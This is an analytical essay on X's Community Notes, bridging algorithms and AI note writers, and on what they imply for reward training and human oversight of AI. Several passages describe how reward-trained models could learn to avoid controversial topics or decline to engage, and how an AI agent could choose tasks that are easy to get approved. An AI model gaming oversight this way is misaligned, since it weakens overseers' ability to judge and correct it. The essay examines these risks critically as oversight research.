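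Real raters may not check carefully either. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied health notes on X and concluded that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. They tested, in order, whether a note's cited evidence was relevant, whether the note represented it faithfully, and whether the note was helpful. Only 73 percent of the human-written notes that X's raters had found helpful passed all three tests.

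The other 27 percent were not necessarily false. AI models judged the notes, and a note could also fail because its evidence was not relevant enough or the last model did not rate it helpful. The *JAMA* study, by contrast, found almost all vaccine notes accurate. Wu and colleagues' result suggests that Helpful status doesn't guarantee careful use of sources.

Their solution is to count a note as helpful only if it passes the first two tests, so that good writing can't make up for a misused source. A developer could add the same rule to RLCF by giving no reward to notes that fail a source check. This would probably improve accuracy more than simulating raters better would. But the developer would have to decide what counts as a faithful use of a source, which would take back some of the authority that Community Notes gives to its contributors.

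Li and colleagues suggest that people keep judging the notes, with better help from AI. One AI could look for flaws in a note while another defended it, and a human rater would decide between them. AI safety researchers call this kind of assistance scalable oversight. It could make the ratings more reliable and so improve any reward model trained on them, but it would take more time from volunteers who already have little to spare.

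### Bland answers and avoided topics

RLCF could make notes bland, as Ovadya and Thorburn feared would happen to feeds. Li and colleagues expect it to settle on one safe style if it simply maximizes the predicted intercept. They propose also rewarding notes that are new in style, framing or research, with human-written notes as examples to learn from.

The proposal to reward novelty is sensible but incomplete, because a model could earn the reward by rewording the same cautious point. Rewarding new evidence would be more useful, but new evidence is harder to measure than new phrasing. The Supernotes experiment gives some reason for optimism, since participants saw the largest improvements in context and source quality. Selecting for broad approval therefore did not leave the notes without substance. But the system chose among only 100 candidates, all of which drew on notes people had already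 written.

Bridging can also affect which subjects get attention. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn (who helped develop the theory of bridging) and colleagues tested it on a dataset of 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple version of bridging raised the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. This is because even a fair-minded article about abortion will probably divide readers more than a good recipe will.

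Milli and colleagues suggest taking the topic into account. Suppose articles about abortion have an average bridging score of 0.10 and recipes average 0.45. An abortion article that scores 0.25 ranks below a recipe that scores 0.40. But the article is 0.15 above the average for its topic, and the recipe is 0.05 below the average for recipes. Ranking by this difference would put the article first.

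The problem would be smaller in AI training if the model couldn't choose its subject. Developers often compare several answers to the same question, so an answer about abortion competes only with other answers about abortion. But a chatbot can still change the subject or refuse to answer, and an AI note writer can choose which posts to work on. If either earns more reward by avoiding controversial subjects, training will teach it to avoid them. Developers would need to compare rewards within topics and check how often the model declines to engage.

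### One answer or several

Even if RLCF solved these problems, it would still aim for a single answer that most people accept. Pluralistic alignment can mean something else. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three kinds in 2024:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers to a question.
- A steerable model answers from a particular perspective when a user asks for it.
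- A distributional model gives different answers about as often as people in a given population would.

RLCF doesn't directly aim for any of these. It could reward a summary of several views if both sides liked it, but the intercept doesn't require a model to mention a view that only one side holds. This matters little for a community note, because everyone who sees the post sees the same short text, but it matters much more for a chatbot that people ask about religion, abortion or how to raise children.

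One alternative is to choose a set of answers rather than the best single one. Representative ranking does this for online comments by applying a fairness standard from elections. On a website with 80 users and room to highlight four comments, 40 moderates, 20 from each side, might like the same bridging comments. The other 40 users might form two groups of 20, one at each end of the spectrum, with each group liking only its own comments. Ranking by diverse approval could then fill all four places with comments the moderates like and leave half the users with nothing they approve of.

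The standard, called justified representation, rules this out. With 80 users and four places, if any 20 people all approve of the same comment, at least one of them must approve of something on the list. In this example, each end of the spectrum would get a comment, and two places would remain for the bridging comments. A chatbot could apply the same standard to the viewpoints it includes in a long answer. The requirement is modest, however, because a group can count as represented when only one of its members is satisfied.

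A second alternative changes the reward itself. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small collection of them, each with a weight. If 70 percent of people prefer answer X to answer Y, then reward models holding 70 percent of the weight should prefer X. They call this property pairwise calibration and measure how far a collection departs from it as

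$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{p} - p^*)^2\right]$$

where $p^*$ is the share of people who prefer one answer to another, $\hat{p}$ is the weighted share of reward models that do, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and pairs of answers. A single reward model has to put either X or Y first. If it chooses X, its error on this pair is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Two reward models that disagree, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, bring the error to zero.

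Halpern and colleagues prove that the collection can be small, because the number of reward models needed for an average error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally intractable in general, so they build an approximate one by adding reward models one at a time, each trained to correct the remaining error. In their experiments, these collections had a lower error than the best possible single reward. The method doesn't require records of who gave which rating, whereas Community Notes depends on each contributor's rating history.

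The developer then uses each reward model to train a separate version of the chatbot. The developer can show users answers from all the versions, let each user choose a version, or pick one at random according to the weights. These options roughly correspond to Sorensen's three kinds of pluralism. Letting users choose could give them the tailored information that Li and colleagues hope Community Notes will counter.

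A calibrated collection of reward models also reproduces a population's mistakes. If 30 percent of raters prefer a false answer about vaccines, reward models with 30 percent of the weight should prefer it too. Halpern and colleagues show that developers can remove extreme outliers with little loss of calibration, but a reward model that reflects one common false belief and is otherwise typical would not count as an outlier. Their method therefore suits questions of value better than questions of fact. Bridging is better when everyone must see the same factual correction, provided someone has checked the sources.

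## Human raters as judges of AI-written notes

On September 2, 2025, X admitted its first AI note writer, an automated account that proposes Community Notes for people to judge. A year later, AI accounts were writing more than half of the notes the public sees. Community Notes is therefore a large live test of an arrangement many AI safety plans rely on, in which AI systems do most of the work and people decide what takes effect.

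Analytics India Magazine reported when X announced the pilot in July 2025 that AI accounts cannot rate notes. The formal decision stays with human raters. They know which notes are AI-written because the rating form labels them.

### How an AI account earns the right to write

Developers connect their systems to Community Notes through the AI Note Writer API, a public programming interface. A new account first writes practice notes that nobody rates. According to Miller and colleagues, software then checks the latest 50. At least 95 percent must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98 percent free of harassment and abuse. A third test uses a model, ClaimOpinion, to predict whether raters will find that a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. None of these checks tests whether the notes are true. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, 32 later submitted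 notes to raters.

From then on, the raters' verdicts determine how much the account may write. Its daily quota depends on a hit rate:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{H - N}{H + N + U}$$

Here $H$ is the number of notes rated helpful, $N$ the number rated not helpful and $U$ the number still undecided. The main version of the formula ignores undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A new account can submit 10 notes a day. A hit rate of 10 percent raises the limit to 50, and 20 percent raises it to the maximum of 500. If raters reject eight of an account's last ten decided notes, the limit falls to two. Human writers average a hit rate of 1.4 percent, which would allow an AI account about five notes a day.

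AI accounts can write notes only on posts in feeds that X supplies. These feeds contain posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether a post is true. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day, each with several requests. The largest has about 24,000, and a single request or question to Grok is enough for a post to enter it. Only accounts with a strong record can use the largest feed, where posts also arrive sooner.

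### The Community Writer

The most prolific AI note writer is X's own Community Writer. It handles a post in four stages:

1. A model estimates how likely the post is to receive a Helpful note, based on its text, its author and how users have reacted to it. In the largest feed, only 17 percent of posts pass.
2. CN Grok and the standard Grok 4.20 research the post. Each can decline to write or produce up to three candidate notes, from which ClaimOpinion picks the best.
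3. Further models try to reject the draft. One predicts the raters' verdict. Another looks for mistakes that sank recent notes, and a third compares images in the post with screenshots of the cited pages.
4. After submission, a deletion model checks the incoming ratings every minute, counted separately for raters on each side and in the middle. It can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings if the note seems unlikely to succeed.

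In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that reached Helpful status, while using 22 percent of the ratings. These figures come from the team that runs it, and they measure approval, not accuracy. The share of ratings is small partly because the deletion model withdraws some notes, which then stop collecting ratings.

Miller and colleagues also counted how many posts passed each stage over the four weeks they studied:

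| Where the post came from | Posts with a draft | Posts with a submitted note | Posts with a Helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small feed | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large feed | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL feed | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL feed | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |
| Second attempts | 8,353 | 1,117 | 58 |
| Revisions | 35,993 | 1,363 | 78 |
| Sum | 239,850 | 40,050 | 3,637 |

The sums overstate the number of different posts, because a post moves into smaller feeds as more users question it, and the system may return to it for a second attempt or a revision. The first column isn't a count of draft notes either, because the system can write up to six for one post. The proportions are still informative, with roughly one draft in six leading to a submission and one submission in eleven leading to a Helpful note.

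Models trained on past ratings therefore do most of the judging, before any person sees a draft. This spares volunteers a great deal of poor material. Raters can reject a bad note that the models let through, but nobody will notice when the models discard a good one. In the largest feed, the first filter alone discarded about a quarter of the posts on which a human-written note reached Helpful status. X could estimate the loss at the later stages by sending raters a small random sample of rejected drafts.

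### How AI notes compare with human ones

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer on X for three months from November 2025. Both had worked with Baxter and Coleman on the RLCF proposal, but they built this system themselves and published its code. The system wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

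Only 13 percent of the AI's notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18 percent of human notes, but the AI's notes were at a disadvantage because it had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, about two-thirds of the human notes came first. Human notes also received nearly twice as many ratings on average, and the penalty in the scoring formula keeps scores low for notes with few ratings.

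The individual ratings favored the AI. After Li and Bakker adjusted for differences between raters, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher on the usual 0-to-1 scale among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. The small gain among right-leaning raters matters because a bridging system needs support from both sides.

Li and Bakker then reran the Community Notes formula using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged an intercept of 0.21 and human notes 0.18. The difference was statistically significant but modest, and the shares reaching Helpful status did not differ significantly. AI notes had the largest advantage on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

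*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a broader study by the R Street Institute, a think tank, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 through March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them. Eighteen percent of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9 percent of the human notes. Among notes that were rated either Helpful or Not Helpful, 88.8 percent of the AI notes and 68.5 percent of the human notes were rated Helpful. The most common criticism raters made of AI notes was that they were unnecessary.

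These gaps are much larger than Li and Bakker's, probably because R Street compared notes on different posts. AI accounts choose from posts that users have already questioned, which should make it easier for their notes to succeed. An account that withdraws failing notes, as the Community Writer does, also avoids some negative verdicts. Li and Bakker's study is therefore the better guide to quality.

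R Street's data are more useful for judging whether AI is replacing human writers. AI output grew from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February, while human output stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month, so AI seems to have added to human work during that period. In June, 42 percent of the posts with a Helpful note had no human-written proposal, and 30 percent had no AI proposal. Humans might have written notes on some of the first group if an AI had not done so first, but AI and human writers often cover different posts.

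### X as the main writer

In May 2026, Indicator reported that eight AI accounts had written 50.3 percent of the visible notes that month, and described the people behind them as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In fact, X was operating the accounts responsible for most published notes. This became clear only around the start of October, when Miller and colleagues released their paper and Baxter discussed it on X. DiResta (2026), writing with two Indicator journalists in the newsletter item *Briefing*, calculated that six X accounts had produced more than 90 percent of AI notes in September and 55 percent of all Helpful notes. DiResta and the journalists conclude that X has taken back much of the power it gave to users.

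X argues that the Community Writer has no special privileges. Miller and colleagues state that it runs outside the company's internal systems, uses only the public interface, and faces the same admission tests and quotas as any other AI account. Its code is open. Most importantly, its notes aren't shown unless raters approve them, and X doesn't override the raters' verdicts. Coleman had told Indicator in May that the growing number of visible AI notes showed that "people clearly value" them.

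This is a good answer to the charge that X decides which notes appear, but a weaker one to the charge that X dominates the supply. An outsider must pay for Grok and for access to X's data, as DiResta points out, while X's engineers get both free. Each account has a quota of 500 notes a day, so the Community Writer would have needed at least three accounts for its June output of about 1,400 a day. X also writes the rules on quotas and feeds for both its own system and its competitors.

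X has gained influence over which posts get a proposed correction and how most corrections are worded. People can still write the notes that the Community Writer leaves out. But a blind spot in one company's models now affects most visible notes, which would matter less if many independent developers had written them. The episode also exposed a gap in the system's transparency, because the public data showed how much each AI account wrote but not who ran it.

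The raters' authority also depends on enough of them taking part. DiResta reports that 88 percent of all notes have the status "needs more ratings," a share that has been fairly stable for three years. The label is misleading because it also covers notes that many people rated without agreeing. In June, 54 percent of notes with this status had fewer than ten ratings, the practical minimum for Helpful status. If the share was the same in September, a little under half of all notes never had a realistic chance of approval. AI did not create this shortage, but its notes compete for the same volunteers' time.

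### Accurate notes that fail, and a false one that spread

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on June 2, 2026, posts on X claimed that a batch of 24,000 votes included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. The Associated Press's automated feed had loaded some candidates' totals one minute before his. County records showed that Pratt received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either main rival. The US attorney in Los Angeles, a Trump appointee, called the claim false.

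In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts making the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total, and 51 of the notes correctly refuted the claim. None of the 60 reached Helpful status, although they had plenty of ratings, because the near-veto that keeps partisan notes off the site also blocked a simple factual correction. People wrote most of the notes and AI accounts wrote 13, with the same result for both.

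The skeptical raters Baxter relies on apparently did not accept these notes, whatever they checked. One deadlock doesn't refute his argument, and R Street found that 15.8 percent of AI notes on politics reached Helpful status, compared with 5.7 percent of human ones. But the Community Writer chooses posts by predicting which will receive a Helpful note, so cases like Pratt's could train it to avoid election rumors. The quota gives other developers an incentive to avoid them too.

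Later that year, the monitoring company NewsGuard searched X for false claims about the midterm elections. Only 13 of the posts it identified had notes, and the other 93.1 percent went uncorrected, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). At least four of the false claims came from Elon Musk, X's owner, and none of those had a note. NewsGuard chose the posts, so the percentage may not hold for election falsehoods in general. It also doesn't measure how often raters failed to approve a proposed note.

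Evidence is sometimes hard for an AI note writer to find. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) explains that many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so DiResta's AI note writer often has to wait for a journalist to publish what an official has already said. One of its notes dealt with a rumor that James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, had been a patient in a mental health facility. *Talarico's Campaign-Trail Absence Sparks False Rumor* (Gore, 2026), published by FactCheck.org, reports that the facility denied this and that Talarico said he had been at home with the flu. An AI can cite such a denial quickly, but only after someone has obtained it.

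Raters do stop bad AI notes. They turned down one that called President Trump a "private citizen" during his second term, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). But a note can mislead people even if raters never approve it. In October 2025, an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note claiming that MSNBC's video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston dated from 2017. The video was new. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that he later deleted. Around that time, Indicator found that the account had become the top contributor to Community Notes. X could reduce this risk by marking unapproved drafts so clearly that a screenshot would show their status.

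Collaborative Notes, the Grok drafts that contributors help to revise, involve people earlier. Engadget reports that when X introduced them in February 2026, only contributors with a strong record could start one. The system determines whether each new version is a real improvement. In the Pratt case, Grok at first confirmed that the screenshot was genuine but missed that the claim was false. The note later became accurate, though it never reached Helpful status. Contributors can repair a promising draft that raters could otherwise only reject. However, this makes raters less independent, because they may go easier on a note they helped to write.

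### What AI oversight could borrow

Open data is the feature most worth copying. Li and Bakker, R Street and DiResta could all test the system because X publishes the notes and ratings. A developer that used human judges to oversee an AI model could also publish the judges' decisions, with private material removed. It should also disclose who operates the systems under review, which X was late to do.

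The separation of writer and judge would also carry over, as would tying how much an AI may do to its record. An AI agent could start with a few low-risk tasks and get more as people approved its work. As on X, though, the agent would have a reason to choose tasks that are easy to get approved.

Giving either side a veto suits some decisions better than others. On X, a deadlock means no note appears. Doing nothing without broad agreement would usually be a sensible default if an AI system proposed something irreversible, such as deleting public records, but it would be a poor one for a system that warns people about an approaching flood.

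People would find it harder to judge the work of AI agents than to judge notes on X. A note has at most 280 characters and must link to a source, according to X's developer documentation, so a volunteer can check it in a few minutes. An AI agent may produce thousands of lines of code or a long chain of actions, and few people could evaluate either. Even for short notes, R Street calculates that AI accounts used 304 ratings for each note that reached Helpful status. The AI notes that reached a verdict took a median of six hours to do so. A company can hold back a new model for weeks while people examine it, but an agent in the middle of a task could rarely wait that long for approval of each step.
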